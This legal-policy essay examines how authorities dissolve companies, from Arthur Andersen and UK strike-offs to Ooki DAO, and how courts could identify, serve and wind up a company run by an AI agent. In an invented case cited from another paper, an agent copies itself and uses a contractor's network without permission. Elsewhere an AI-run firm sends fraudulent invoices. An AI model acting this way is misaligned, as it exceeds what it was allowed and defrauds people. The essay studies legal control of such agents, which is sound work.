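Officials today often hesitate to threaten a company's existence because its workers, creditors and investors may suffer for decisions they did not make. The usual cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, a major accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. In 2002, federal prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction of justice over the destruction of Enron records.

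The prosecutors had offered a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid conviction if it meets agreed conditions. Andersen refused it and demanded that the government clear the firm, according to the scholar Buell in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*. The firm also ran an aggressive publicity campaign featuring its employees (Brickey 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*). A jury convicted Andersen in June after a six-week trial.

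Andersen's sentence was only a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. But the firm agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August, which in effect closed the business, and about 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. The U.S. Supreme Court later reversed the conviction, too late to save the firm. Ainslie notes in *Indicting corporations revisited* that Andersen also had problems unrelated to Enron, so the prosecution may not fully explain its collapse.

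Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, tested whether convictions usually have this effect. He used a public database of convicted organisations to see what happened to publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the counts from his draft:

- 36 of the 51 companies were still in business on the same stock exchange, with no merger, acquisition or name change.
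- 11 had merged with or joined another company on favourable terms.
- 4 had failed, but Markoff did not attribute any of the failures to the conviction.

This is good evidence that a conviction does not normally put a public company out of business, but it does not show that conviction is always safe. Prosecutors may have offered deferred prosecution to the companies they thought most fragile, leaving stronger ones in the sample. Andersen was a partnership, so a study of publicly traded companies does not cover it. Markoff also accepts an exception for companies whose core business a conviction would threaten, and would reserve deferred prosecution for them.

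More importantly, Markoff's results cannot show how much harm dissolving those 51 companies would have caused, because a company can keep trading after a conviction but not after dissolution.

Fear of the harm that penalties can cause affects officials' decisions. Atkinson found in *Corporate Liability, Collateral Consequences, and Capital Structure* that the vast majority of government bodies that set penalties for organisations have policies for reducing them to avoid such harm. Officials grant these reductions, but often misjudge the finances of the public companies that receive them.

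The lesson of Andersen can't explain the original decline, though, because it came about sixty years later. Hall cites an older criticism along similar lines, that court-ordered dissolutions closed factories, put people out of work and discouraged investors. But courts could limit this damage. In the Puerto Rico case, the receiver's task was to keep the enterprise running until a final settlement. *The Science Fiction of Corporate Liability* proposes a modern version, in which a company that offends repeatedly could face dissolution but a trustee would protect innocent employees and shareholders. Concern for workers is therefore a reason to dissolve a company carefully, and as an explanation for the decline it looks largely like later rationalisation.

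### The case that revocation did not work

Some critics think charter revocation became rare because it did not work. Hall, who wants to revive revocation, accepts that a company's operators may move to another state. The sugar trust, Standard Oil and Waters-Pierce all kept their businesses going after losing in court. An attorney general who had watched these cases could reasonably have preferred a regulator that could keep imposing penalties.

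This argument is strong for large combinations, and it fits the early decline in the East. It is weaker for smaller companies when a court also took control of their property. Courts appointed someone to wind up the business of the Louisiana savings company, the Ohio margarine company and the Puerto Rican landowner. A receivership did not guarantee success, as the second Waters-Pierce case showed. Revocation seems to have worked poorly when the same people kept the assets and could easily obtain another charter.

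### A company with no employees

The concern about jobs largely disappears when a company is run by an AI agent and has no employees. Closing it would not cause job losses like the 28,000 at Andersen, and it would have no workers to feature in a publicity campaign. Closure could still harm customers who have paid for services they have not received and suppliers who are waiting for payment. An AI-run company could also have many investors to protect, although one with a single member would have few.

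The preference for milder remedies would also weaken if no human controlled the company. A fine takes the company's money but may not worry anyone, and an injunction works best when somebody fears punishment for disobeying it. These remedies remain more effective if a human owner still responds to them.

Easy incorporation and competition between states would matter as much for AI-run companies, and perhaps more. A factory owner who reincorporates in another state still has a factory that officials can find, but an AI-run company may have no premises, and an agent can now prepare a new company's papers in one conversation. Broad purpose clauses would make little difference to a business that commits fraud, because fraud is not a lawful purpose.

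A state could also seek revocation for violations of the law governing a company's creation, such as the forged signatures in the 1988 Ohio case. The Ohio Supreme Court held that it had no discretion to refuse forfeiture once the state had proved such a violation. Other states' statutes may give judges more choice, as Oregon's did. But where a similar rule applies, an agent that forms a company with a false signature could expose the company to revocation before it does any business.

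## How companies are dissolved by public authorities today

Public authorities today usually dissolve companies without a trial. Between April and September 2026, the UK's registrar of companies compulsorily struck off 174,269 companies, typically because they had stopped filing annual documents (Ingham, *UK company dissolutions reach 787,120 as Crown collects £129m*, 2026). Courts wound up only 52 UK companies in the public interest in the year to March 2026. American attorneys general can still sue to dissolve a company, as they did through quo warranto in the nineteenth century, but the organisations they close now tend to be small charities.

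| | Administrative dissolution | Public-interest winding-up | Attorney general's suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | US states and the UK | Britain | US states |
| Usual ground | Missing filings, unpaid tax, no registered agent or no directors | Harmful conduct that an investigation has uncovered | Fraud or abuse of the company's legal powers |
| Who decides | A registrar | A court, on a government petition | A court, or the parties in a settlement |
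| Speed | About three or four months | Often months, but a provisional liquidator can take control almost immediately | Months to years |
| Volume | 174,269 in the UK in six months of 2026 | 52 in 2025–26 | No national count |
| Reversal | Often by filing a form, for several years | By appeal or another court order | By appeal |

### Administrative dissolution in the United States

In most US states, the registrar is the secretary of state. Many states base their rules on the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that an American Bar Association committee maintains. It works roughly as follows:

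1. A company falls 60 days behind with its annual report or franchise tax, or goes 60 days without a registered agent, the person or firm it must name to accept legal papers.
2. The secretary of state sends the company a written notice.
3. The company has 60 days to fix the problem or show that there isn't one.
4. If it does neither, the secretary of state signs a certificate of dissolution, without a hearing.

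Deadlines vary by state, and most states have similar rules for LLCs. The United States has no national company register, so there is no national total to compare with the British one.

The company still exists after the certificate is issued, but Wolters Kluwer's *How to close an LLC* (2025) explains that a dissolved LLC exists only to wind up its affairs. It keeps its property, and creditors can still sue it. The registrar doesn't appoint anyone to wind up the company, so a business run by software could carry on unlawfully if nobody read the notices. People who knowingly keep trading for a dissolved company risk personal liability for its new debts, but that risk does not deter software.

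A company can usually undo the dissolution by filing the missing reports and paying what it owes. The model act allows two years for this, and some states allow longer. The law then treats the reinstated company as if it had never been dissolved, so contracts it signed while dissolved normally stand. Courts have disagreed about whether reinstatement also frees the people who acted for the company during that time from personal liability.

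The ease of reinstatement has attracted criminals. According to Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to companies, identity thieves search state records for dissolved companies, reinstate them, change their details and try to borrow money in their names. An AI agent that can file formation papers could probably file reinstatement papers too.

### Strike-off in the United Kingdom

Under the Companies Act 2006, Companies House, the UK registrar, can begin striking a company off the register when it believes the company is no longer operating, for example because the company has not filed its accounts or has no directors. The registrar writes to the company twice, allowing 14 days for a reply each time, and then publishes a notice in the Gazette, an official journal. If nobody gives a good reason to stop within two months, the registrar can strike the company off, so the standard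 process takes at least about three months. The company legally dissolves when a further Gazette notice appears, usually about a week after strike-off.

Companies House recorded 787,120 dissolutions in the year to March 2026, equal to about one in seven of the companies on the register at the end of that year. That total includes companies whose own directors applied to close them. In the six months to September 2026, 48.6 percent of dissolutions were voluntary closures, 46.9 percent were compulsory strike-offs, and the rest were liquidations.

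Between April and June 2026, Companies House issued 126,219 first notices of compulsory strike-off and completed 67,815 compulsory strike-offs (*Incorporated companies in the UK*, 2026). The difference does not show how many companies avoided being struck off, because the two figures cover different companies at different stages and the registrar paused some processing in June after its online services failed. Only 183 of the first notices used a faster procedure that Companies House gained in 2025.

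A British company ceases to exist when the registrar dissolves it, so it can no longer act. There is no winding-up period like the American one. Whatever the company still owned passes to the Crown as bona vacantia, or ownerless property. The Treasury Solicitor's *Accounts for the Crown's Nominee for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) put receipts from dissolved companies at £129 million, up from £104 million the year before. The division that handles the property processed 100,668 cases worth less than £300 each, referred by banks and other financial institutions.

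The Crown takes the company's property but not its ordinary debts, so a creditor who wants payment may need to have the company restored, which is usually possible for six years. A restored company regains its assets, or the proceeds if the Crown has sold them, and the law treats it as having existed throughout. In 2025–26 the Crown paid £35 million back to directors and shareholders. Companies House recorded only 1,642 restorations between April and June 2026, about one for every hundred companies it struck off.

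This transfer works well for money in a bank, because the bank can identify the dissolved customer and hand over the balance. It works less well for crypto in a self-held wallet, because the Crown would legally own the tokens but would not have the private key.

### Companies with false addresses

British authorities have also used strike-off against suspected crime. Stevens & Bolton's *The great British strike off targeting fraudsters* describes an operation in which the registrar struck off 11,500 companies for breaking the rules on registered offices. Officers visited 11 addresses and found no business activity. One provider had registered between 4,000 and 5,000 companies at a single London address, although they were based elsewhere in the UK or overseas. According to Mondaq, the National Economic Crime Centre coordinated the operation and targeted places and companies it believed were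 helping criminals.

An address is a convenient ground for dissolution because an official can check it without proving fraud. Companies House can also replace a doubtful address with its own default address, and had done so for more than 140,000 companies by January 2026, according to its *Becoming the trusted guardian of corporate transparency* (2026). An AI-run company with no premises could fail the same address check unless somebody supplied it with a genuine address.

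Administrative dissolution mostly catches companies that neglect routine obligations, so it is poorly suited to AI-run companies. Software can track deadlines, file annual returns and pay small fees, and an agent that did so could defraud customers for years without giving the registrar a routine ground to act. Since November 2025, directors and controlling owners of UK companies have had to verify their identities. This makes it harder to keep a company going without a human, although a director normally verifies only once.

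### Public-interest winding-up in Britain

In Britain, section 124A of the Insolvency Act 1986 lets the government ask a court to wind up a company when an official investigation suggests that this would serve the public interest, even if the company is solvent and files everything on time.

The case usually begins with the Insolvency Service, the government agency that investigates corporate misconduct. Its investigators can require a company to produce documents and explain them. If they find serious problems, the Secretary of State can petition the court, and a judge decides whether ending the company would be "just and equitable".

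The judge assesses the public interest rather than simply accepting the government's view of it. A company may still be wound up after it stops the conduct. In *Re Walter L. Jacob & Co. Ltd* (1989), the Court of Appeal ordered the winding up of a securities dealer that had already stopped trading.

A company might empty its accounts between the petition and the hearing. The court can therefore appoint a provisional liquidator, who takes control of the company property and records covered by the court's order. In an urgent case, the court can do this before the company knows about the petition. If the court later winds up the company, the official receiver, a public official, normally becomes liquidator and takes over from the directors. Any transfer of the company's property after the petition is then void unless a judge approves it.

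For an AI-run company, this order of events matters more than the eventual dissolution. A provisional liquidator takes charge while the company still exists and can use its rights to instruct its bank, cancel its cloud contracts and demand its passwords, whereas a strike-off removes the company and leaves nobody in charge of what it was running. The liquidator still has to find the accounts, contracts and passwords, and a bank or cloud firm abroad may not recognise a British appointment straight away.

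Courts make few of these orders. In 2025–26, the Insolvency Service selected 273 live companies for investigation and concluded 185 investigations, while courts made 52 winding-up orders (Insolvency Service, 2026). Some orders probably came from investigations that had finished earlier, so dividing 52 by 185 does not give a success rate. The monthly number of orders ranged from none in June and December 2025 to 12 in January 2026. By comparison, the registrar compulsorily struck off an average of about 950 companies a day between April and September 2026.

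The figure is probably low because investigators must gather evidence for each case and a judge must hear it. Investigators also have other tools, such as director disqualification, and the agency's enforcement work led to 1,153 disqualifications in the same year.

### Suits by American attorneys general

State laws commonly let an attorney general ask a court to dissolve a corporation that obtained its charter by fraud or kept abusing its powers. Attorneys general also supervise charities, which partly explains why so many modern cases involve non-profits. No official national count of these cases exists. The best-known attempts since 1990 had very different outcomes.

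| Target | State | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Council for Tobacco Research and Tobacco Institute | New York | Both closed under agreements that followed a 1998 suit |
| Unocal | California | The attorney general rejected a citizens' petition in 1998 |
| Donald J. Trump Foundation | New York | Agreed in 2018 to dissolve under court supervision |
| National Rifle Association | New York | A judge refused dissolution in 2022 |
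| Trump Organization companies | New York | A judge ordered the cancellation of their certificates in 2023 and withdrew the order in 2024 |
| Annunciation House | Texas | The state won a preliminary ruling in 2025 and dropped the suit in 2026 |
| Jolt Initiative | Texas | The state dropped the suit in 2026 |
| Auto Tech Donations | Minnesota | An agreement filed in October 2026 required dissolution |

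The two tobacco bodies were non-profit corporations financed by cigarette makers. New York's attorney general, Dennis Vacco, sued to dissolve them in 1998, arguing that they had misled the public about smoking while enjoying the benefits of non-profit status. The council agreed to a dissolution plan that year, and the national tobacco settlement in November required both bodies to close. The settlement also barred the manufacturers, which stayed in business, from recreating the council in any form. New York had no such ban in 1891, when the sugar trust reorganized as a New Jersey company.

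In September 1998, a coalition of activists petitioned California's attorney general, Dan Lungren, to seek revocation of the oil company Unocal's charter over environmental damage and alleged human rights abuses in Burma. Lungren refused within days, so no court considered whether the allegations justified revocation. Like the private individuals in nineteenth-century Massachusetts, the petitioners could not force the state to act.

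#### The NRA and the Trump Organization

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued in 2020 to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group with millions of members and a New York charter. The NRA filed for bankruptcy in 2021 and planned to reincorporate in Texas, but a federal judge dismissed the filing. In March 2022, Justice Joel Cohen rejected the claims for dissolution. The state had alleged that executives enriched themselves at the NRA's expense, but Cohen did not think this was the kind of public harm that justified a "corporate death penalty." Arkansas's Justice Lacy had made a similar distinction in the 1840s. The other claims went ahead, and in 2024 a jury found the group's longtime leader liable for misusing its money.

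James's case against the Trump Organization came closer to ending a large business. In September 2023, Justice Arthur Engoron ruled that Donald Trump and several of his companies had committed fraud by overstating the value of their assets. He ordered the companies' New York business certificates canceled and planned for receivers to manage the dissolution of the companies. It was unclear how this would work, because those certificates register trade names and do not create companies. An appeals court put the order on hold, and in February 2024 Engoron withdrew it and relied on an independent monitor instead. In August 2025, the appeals court threw out a financial penalty that had grown to about $500 million with interest, but left other restrictions on the business in place.

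#### Small charities

Attorneys general have had more success with small organisations. On 7 October 2026, Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, filed an agreement requiring Auto Tech Donations, a charity that collected used vehicles, to dissolve. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison dissolves vehicle donation nonprofit for noncompliance* (2026), the charity's president had resold donated vehicles for personal benefit. The charity also had no functioning board and kept inadequate records. The president had to repay donors and may never again run or set up a non-profit.

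Similar cases appear in NASCO's *Annual Report on State Enforcement and Regulation* (2026), a selection of work by state charity regulators. In January 2026, officials in Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia reached a settlement that shut down two youth clubs. The clubs had recruited children to sell candy door to door and told buyers the money would pay for scholarships, but the adults in charge kept it. Oregon is seeking to dissolve a disaster-relief charity whose leader allegedly diverted nearly $837,000.

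In a Massachusetts case from the same collection, the state sued two corporations and their principals over money that veterans had collected outside grocery stores. The corporations defaulted because they had no lawyers, and the court ordered their principals to seek dissolution. A company run by software could default in the same way, but if it had no principals, the court would have no one to give that order to.

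### Texas and the risk of political misuse

Texas revived quo warranto on a larger scale under Attorney General Ken Paxton, a Republican. On 7 February 2024, Paxton's office demanded records from Annunciation House, a network of migrant shelters in El Paso. The organisation challenged the demand in court the next day. Within days, Paxton sought to revoke its registration and accused it of human smuggling, according to KVIA's *After nearly 3 years, AG Ken Paxton drops fight* (2026). Its director denied the accusation and said the shelters served migrants whom federal immigration authorities had already processed and released.

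A district judge blocked Paxton's case, but the Texas Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2025. It held that the attorney general could proceed with quo warranto but did not decide whether Annunciation House had broken the law, and no court ever did. On 9 November 2026, six days after Paxton lost an election for the U.S. Senate, his office dropped the suit and gave up the right to bring it again.

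Other suits ended the same month. The state dropped its attempt to shut down FIEL Houston, an immigrant aid group (García, *Ken Paxton drops lawsuit against Texas immigrant group FIEL*, 2026), and then a suit that sought to ban a Muslim civil rights group from Texas. It also dismissed its case against the Jolt Initiative, a Latino voting group. That case had followed a Fox News host's unsubstantiated comments about illegal voter registration, according to Serrano (*Lawsuit against Latino voting group Jolt Initiative dropped*, 2026). Paxton's elected successor, Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, plans to review all the remaining lawsuits (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*, 2026).

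Ortiz (2026), in *Paxton Waves White Flag, Drops Politically-Motivated Lawsuits Against Immigrant Advocacy Groups*, called the cases against Annunciation House and FIEL baseless. The withdrawals show how much these suits depended on who held the office, but they do not prove the suits were baseless, since an outgoing official may have other reasons to drop a case. The concern about political motivation also applies to James, a Democrat, because the NRA and Trump were both prominent opponents of her party.

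Courts prevented the most extreme outcomes in New York, but a court's eventual refusal to dissolve an organization does not undo the harm done by the case. Annunciation House spent nearly three years under threat of closure. Legal fees and nervous donors may do an advocacy group much of the damage that a dissolution order would.

The case for keeping the power to dissolve is strongest when the organisation exists mainly to defraud people. A fine on a sham charity comes out of money that donors meant for someone else, and the charity can then go back to fundraising. Legislatures could abolish or narrow the power, but they too can act for partisan reasons. Westhoff (2026), in *The Common Law Powers of State Attorneys General*, argues that state constitutions should protect attorneys general from this kind of interference.

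Specific grounds for dissolution would reduce the risk of political abuse better than trusting whoever holds the office. A judge can check whether a charity has a working board and proper accounts, as in Minnesota, without assessing its political aims. A requirement that a company have a reachable human in charge would be similarly easy to check, though an official could still enforce it only against opponents.

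Some states are imposing new rules on corporations. In November 2026, Montana voters passed an initiative that bans corporations from donating to political causes, and its backers have asked to defend it in court (O'Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*). A ban on donations does not by itself give a state the power to dissolve a company, but a company that breaks Hawaii's 2026 law can lose its corporate status.

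### Which companies authorities actually dissolve

Authorities mostly dissolve companies that are dormant, small or fraudulent. The compulsory strike-offs mainly involve companies that appear to have stopped operating, although the official counts do not show how many were still trading. Authorities also wind up active companies in the public interest, but only about one a week. In the American cases above, the organisations that closed were mostly small or had agreed to close. The NRA and the Trump Organization, which had money, lawyers and a reason to fight, both survived.

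An AI-run company that commits fraud would not look dormant, but it might be as easy to defeat in court as a small charity. The invented company Larkspur LLC, for example, could well lose by default because its owner is unresponsive. But its AI agent could keep sending invoices after the judgment unless the court also appointed someone to take control of the company's property.

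## Finding the company, its owners and someone to serve

A court cannot stop an AI-run business until someone identifies a defendant. The victim of a fraudulent invoice may have only an email address and a bank account number. An authority must work out from these which software acted, which legal entity it acted for, who owns or operates that entity, and who can accept court papers for it. Finding someone to accept the papers is often the easiest step, because that person need not control the entity or the software.

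### Which agent acted

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an invented case set in 2030. A user lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents, which use an outside mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The logs show that an agent with a particular build number approved the routing. Nobody admits to running it, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

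Arbel and colleagues distinguish between thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties an AI agent's act to a human who can answer for it, much as a bank's identity checks tie a payment to a customer. Thick identity picks out one persistent AI actor with stable goals from among the copies, sub-agents and models involved.

Establishing thin identity can be harder than ordinary detective work because people have reasons to obstruct it. Anyone who runs an agent risks liability for what it does, so even a careful user may prefer that nobody can trace it. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

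Arbel and colleagues argue for thick identity partly because human liability has limits. An owner may be dead, abroad or unable to pay, and even a careful owner can't predict everything an agent will do. They want the law to impose consequences on AI agents as well as their owners, just as it holds both employees and employers responsible for harm.

They use twins, Anna and Betty, to show why those consequences must fall on the right agent. Suppose officials always punish Anna for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to stop. But if each twin is content as long as either succeeds, officials have to treat them as one agent and punish both. By the same reasoning, a hundred copies of a program might be one agent or a hundred, depending on whether they pursue the same goals.

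A court doesn't need to settle this to dissolve a company or freeze its account, since the company's name may be enough. Thick identity matters more for stopping the agent itself, because shutting down one copy achieves little if another carries on with the same plan. Arbel and colleagues' claim that penalties would deter AI agents is less certain. They base it on the goal-directed behaviour of current models and on an online simulation in which models respond to changing legal incentives. For a penalty to deter a real agent, the agent would also have to learn of it and lose something it needed. Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a company that humans would own and AI agents would run.

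### Which entity it acted for

Linking the software to a company takes separate evidence. A company's name on an invoice is weak evidence because anyone can put it there. It would be better to show that the agent used the company's logins or directed payments to its bank account.

Under the E-SIGN Act, a federal law from 2000, nobody can void a contract just because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract is supposed to bind. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that the Act leaves courts to decide when an action is attributable.

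An agent may also pass for a human. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which an online marketplace accused the developer of an AI browser agent of disguising automated activity as ordinary browsing. The marketplace knew which firm had built the agent and won a preliminary injunction, but the injunction is on hold during an appeal.

### Who owns the company

State records may not show who owns a company. A Delaware LLC's founding certificate names its registered agent but need not name its members (the owners). The registered agent is often a commercial firm that accepts legal papers for thousands of companies. Delaware requires each LLC to give its registered agent a human contact's details, but that person can be an employee and may have since left the company.

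A bank is usually a better lead because it must check who is behind a business account. An investigator with a subpoena could obtain the records of an identity check like Meow's. These records show who passed the check when the account opened, but not who controls the company now. A self-held crypto wallet requires no identity check.

The IRS should also have the responsible party's name from the company's EIN application, but federal confidentiality rules restrict how it shares tax information with other authorities.

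Congress tried to fill this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. Under the original rules, many kinds of businesses had to report their owners, officers and other controllers to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Leddy writes in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* that supporters expected the reports to help investigators uncover the abuse of shell companies.

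In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners. On 11 August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and said it would delete the information it already held about US persons, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The final rule took effect three days later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the rule would relieve millions of law-abiding owners of a burden without compromising national security.

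Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that only certain companies formed under foreign law and registered to do business in a US state must still report their beneficial owners, and they don't have to name American owners. A foreigner who forms a new Delaware LLC therefore doesn't have to report, but might have to after registering an existing foreign company there.

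The loss matters, but a full register would not have solved the problem, because companies supplied the information themselves. Texas learned in 1906 that Henry Clay Pierce had sworn falsely about who owned the Waters-Pierce Oil Company. Britain's identity checks make false names harder to use, but they can't show whether a verified owner is watching what the company does.

### California's rule on AI autonomy

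If investigators find the owner, the owner may argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to Baker McKenzie, a California law passed in 2025 rules out that defence for defendants who developed, modified or used the AI system. They can still contest whether the AI caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether others share the blame.

The law stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but that doesn't help a victim if nobody can find the owner. It also doesn't make a member pay an LLC's debts merely because the company used AI. A victim could instead sue the model's developer, which is usually easy to find. The developer couldn't blame the AI's autonomy either, but it could reasonably argue that it could not have foreseen what one customer's agent would do.

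### How a regulator served Ooki DAO

In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, sued Ooki DAO, which had no known address, officers or registered agent. Ooki DAO was a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group whose members vote with crypto tokens and carry out decisions through programs on a blockchain. No AI agent ran it, but the CFTC faced many of the problems that an AI-run business could create.

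The business began as an ordinary company, bZeroX LLC, founded by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner. Its Ethereum software let customers bet on crypto prices with borrowed money. The company held administrator keys that could change the code, pause trading and move customers' funds. In August 2021 it handed control to the DAO, whose token holders then decided how to use the keys. The CFTC alleged that the founders did this to make the business "enforcement-proof."

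On 22 September 2022, the CFTC settled with bZeroX and its founders and sued Ooki DAO. bZeroX and its founders paid $250,000, according to Blockworks' *CFTC Legally Served Ooki DAO via Website Help Bot, Court Rules*. The CFTC delivered the court papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them on its discussion forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this method on 3 October and treated the delivery as effective from the day of the suit, according to the National Law Review's *CFTC Ooki DAO Enforcement Action Update*.

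Two investment firms and two crypto advocacy groups asked Orrick to reconsider. They argued that the DAO was a technology rather than a group of people, and that the CFTC should have served individual token holders. In Fortune's *The obscure DAO at the center of a case* (2022), Justin Slaughter of Paradigm, one of the firms, compared the chat-box method to throwing a subpoena into the middle of Union Square. The law professor J.W. Verret suspected that the CFTC hoped nobody would answer.

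The critics had a point about the individuals. At a hearing in December, the CFTC disclosed that Bean and Kistner still held tokens. Baker McKenzie's *Service of process on DAO* (2022) recounts that Orrick then questioned why the agency had never explained its failure to serve them. He ordered the CFTC to serve both founders, and it did.

Orrick upheld the service on 20 December in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). He first considered whether anyone could sue the DAO. California allows suits against an unincorporated association, meaning two or more people who join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. Orrick found that the token holders met this test because they governed the DAO together.

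Orrick then considered how to serve it. Federal Rule 4(h) lets a plaintiff deliver papers to an organisation's officer or authorised agent, or use a method that state law allows. California's usual methods didn't suit an organisation without officers or an address, so he used a fallback rule that permits any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice." He relied on a 2002 appeal decision that had approved email service on a business whose street address was not easy for the public to find.

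There was also good evidence that the message had arrived. People discussed the suit on the forum, the DAO's Twitter account posted about it, and there was an informal vote on how to respond.

An AI agent with a crypto wallet and no company would be harder to sue than one that does business through an LLC. Software is not a person, so a group of programs could not form an association under California's definition, and the authority would have to find a human or company behind them.

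### The default judgment

Ooki DAO had until 10 January 2023 to respond. When it missed the deadline, the CFTC asked for a default judgment (CoinDesk, 2023). Orrick called the DAO's absence a "strategic decision." It was a sensible one because anyone who appeared to defend the DAO might have identified themselves as a member and become personally liable, as the lawyer Jason Civalleri explained in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. The risk was real, because the earlier settlement had found the founders liable, as members, for debts arising from the DAO's violations (CFTC, 2023).

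Orrick ruled for the CFTC on 8 June 2023 in the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), accepting the agency's allegations as true because nobody had contested the facts. He found that the court had authority over the DAO because token holders had voted while in the United States and the founders had acted on its behalf there. The DAO had offered illegal trades, acted as an unregistered broker and failed to set up the required customer checks. The penalty was $214,514 for each of the three violations, or $643,542 in total.

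Orrick also banned the DAO from trading and ordered it to remove the web pages that offered its illegal services to Americans. The court's *Judgment* (2023) required any US web host or domain registrar that received actual notice to remove the pages within its control, preserve related documents and tell the CFTC about any other Ooki sites. Orrick reasoned that shutting down the website might be the only way to give the injunction any effect.

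### Whether Ooki DAO complied

The DAO never responded in court, but it blocked users in the United States after the CFTC sued, according to CoinDesk (2023). The suit appears to have changed the DAO's conduct before any judge ordered it to.

The evidence after the judgment is thinner. DefiLlama's *Ooki (OOKI)*, a page on a site that tracks crypto projects, gives the value of the tokens held in the DAO's software:

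| Date | Value of tokens held |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2021 | $99.99 million |
| 31 December 2022 | $485,202 |
| 31 December 2023 | $567,185 |
| 31 December 2024 | $5,113 |
| 11 June 2025 | $27,514 |

Nearly all of the decline came before the June 2023 judgment, so the judgment can't have caused it. The programs still held some tokens two years later, but this doesn't prove that the DAO disobeyed, because the tokens could have belonged to foreign users or to people who had abandoned them.

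Public sources don't establish whether a host took down ooki.com because of the order, or whether anyone paid the penalty. DefiLlama valued the DAO's treasury at zero, which would leave little to collect there. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO default judgment* noted that the CFTC would still face the difficulty of connecting tokens to real people.

### Whom an injunction binds

Under Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal injunction binds the parties to the case, their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. It binds each of them only if they have actual notice of the order. State courts have their own rules.

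In this rule, an "agent" is a person or firm that acts for a party. Although a court can't punish software for contempt, it can punish a human who knows about the order and keeps running the software in defiance of it. In *Wilson v. United States* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court treated a command to a corporation as a command to the people responsible for its affairs, who could go to jail if they prevented the corporation from obeying.

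Courts enforce most injunctions through civil contempt. A judge can impose a fine that grows each day or jail a person until they comply. Jail requires a human within the court's reach, and a fine requires property that officials can seize. If a company has neither, the fine will keep growing but go unpaid. Arbel and colleagues would answer that an AI agent might respond to a fine that took money it needed for computing, but this also requires money the court can reach.

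A court may be able to reach outside firms when it can't reach the company, but Rule 65 limits this. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a family won a default injunction against people who had posted defamatory statements online and never appeared in court. One website refused to remove the posts, and a federal appeals court held that the site was not bound, because doing nothing after the injunction was not active participation. The Ooki judgment addressed web hosts directly, but no host appears to have challenged it, so the case doesn't settle how far a judge can bind outside firms.

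### Serving Larkspur LLC

If a federal agency sued Larkspur, the hypothetical Delaware company whose AI agent sends fraudulent invoices, the agency could learn much of what it needed to know from ordinary records.

| What the agency needs | Where it could look | What could remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The software that sent the invoices | Email and server logs | Whether other copies exist |
| The entity behind it | The account that received the payments | Whether the agent also uses other companies |
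| The owner | The bank's identity records | Whether the owner is alive and still has the passwords |
| Someone to serve | Delaware's company records | Whether any human reads the papers |

Serving Larkspur would be much simpler than serving Ooki DAO. The agency delivers the papers to the registered agent, and service is valid even if the member never replies. Larkspur normally has 21 days to respond. The AI agent might read the papers if the registered agent forwards them by email, but it can't represent the company in court, where a company must appear through a lawyer. If no lawyer responds for Larkspur in time, the agency could seek a default judgment and an injunction.

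The injunction would bind Larkspur, but contempt might not stop the invoices. The registered agent has no power to stop them. The member could face contempt if they learned of the order and chose to let the AI agent continue. That would not be possible if the member had died, or had never heard of the case and so lacked the actual notice that Rule 65 requires.

In this respect Ooki DAO was an easier target than Larkspur. It was harder to serve, but people read the papers, discussed them and controlled a website they could close to Americans. Larkspur has a proper address for legal papers but perhaps nobody who will act on them. To stop the invoices, the agency would need a firm that can cut off the company's services, or a court-appointed receiver who can take over its accounts.

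## Dissolving and winding up a company run by an AI agent

In Delaware, the attorney general can sue to end a company, and the court can then appoint a receiver, who can give orders to the company's bank and cloud providers. Delaware has had this power over corporations since at least 1953, but over LLCs only since 2018. A bill drafted in June 2026 would create a special type of company for AI agents and give officials a faster way to end such companies.

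### Forfeiture and cancellation in Delaware

Section 284 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery, which handles the state's company disputes, to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers. These grounds are much the same as in nineteenth-century quo warranto cases. The attorney general can't sue over nonuse during a corporation's first two years. After revoking a charter, the court can appoint a receiver to wind up the business.

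A dissolved Delaware corporation continues to exist for three years, or longer if the court allows, to settle its affairs. Any creditor, shareholder or director, or anyone else who shows good cause, can at any time ask the court to appoint a receiver. Once an AI-run corporation has dissolved, a victim can therefore seek a receiver without waiting for the state to act.

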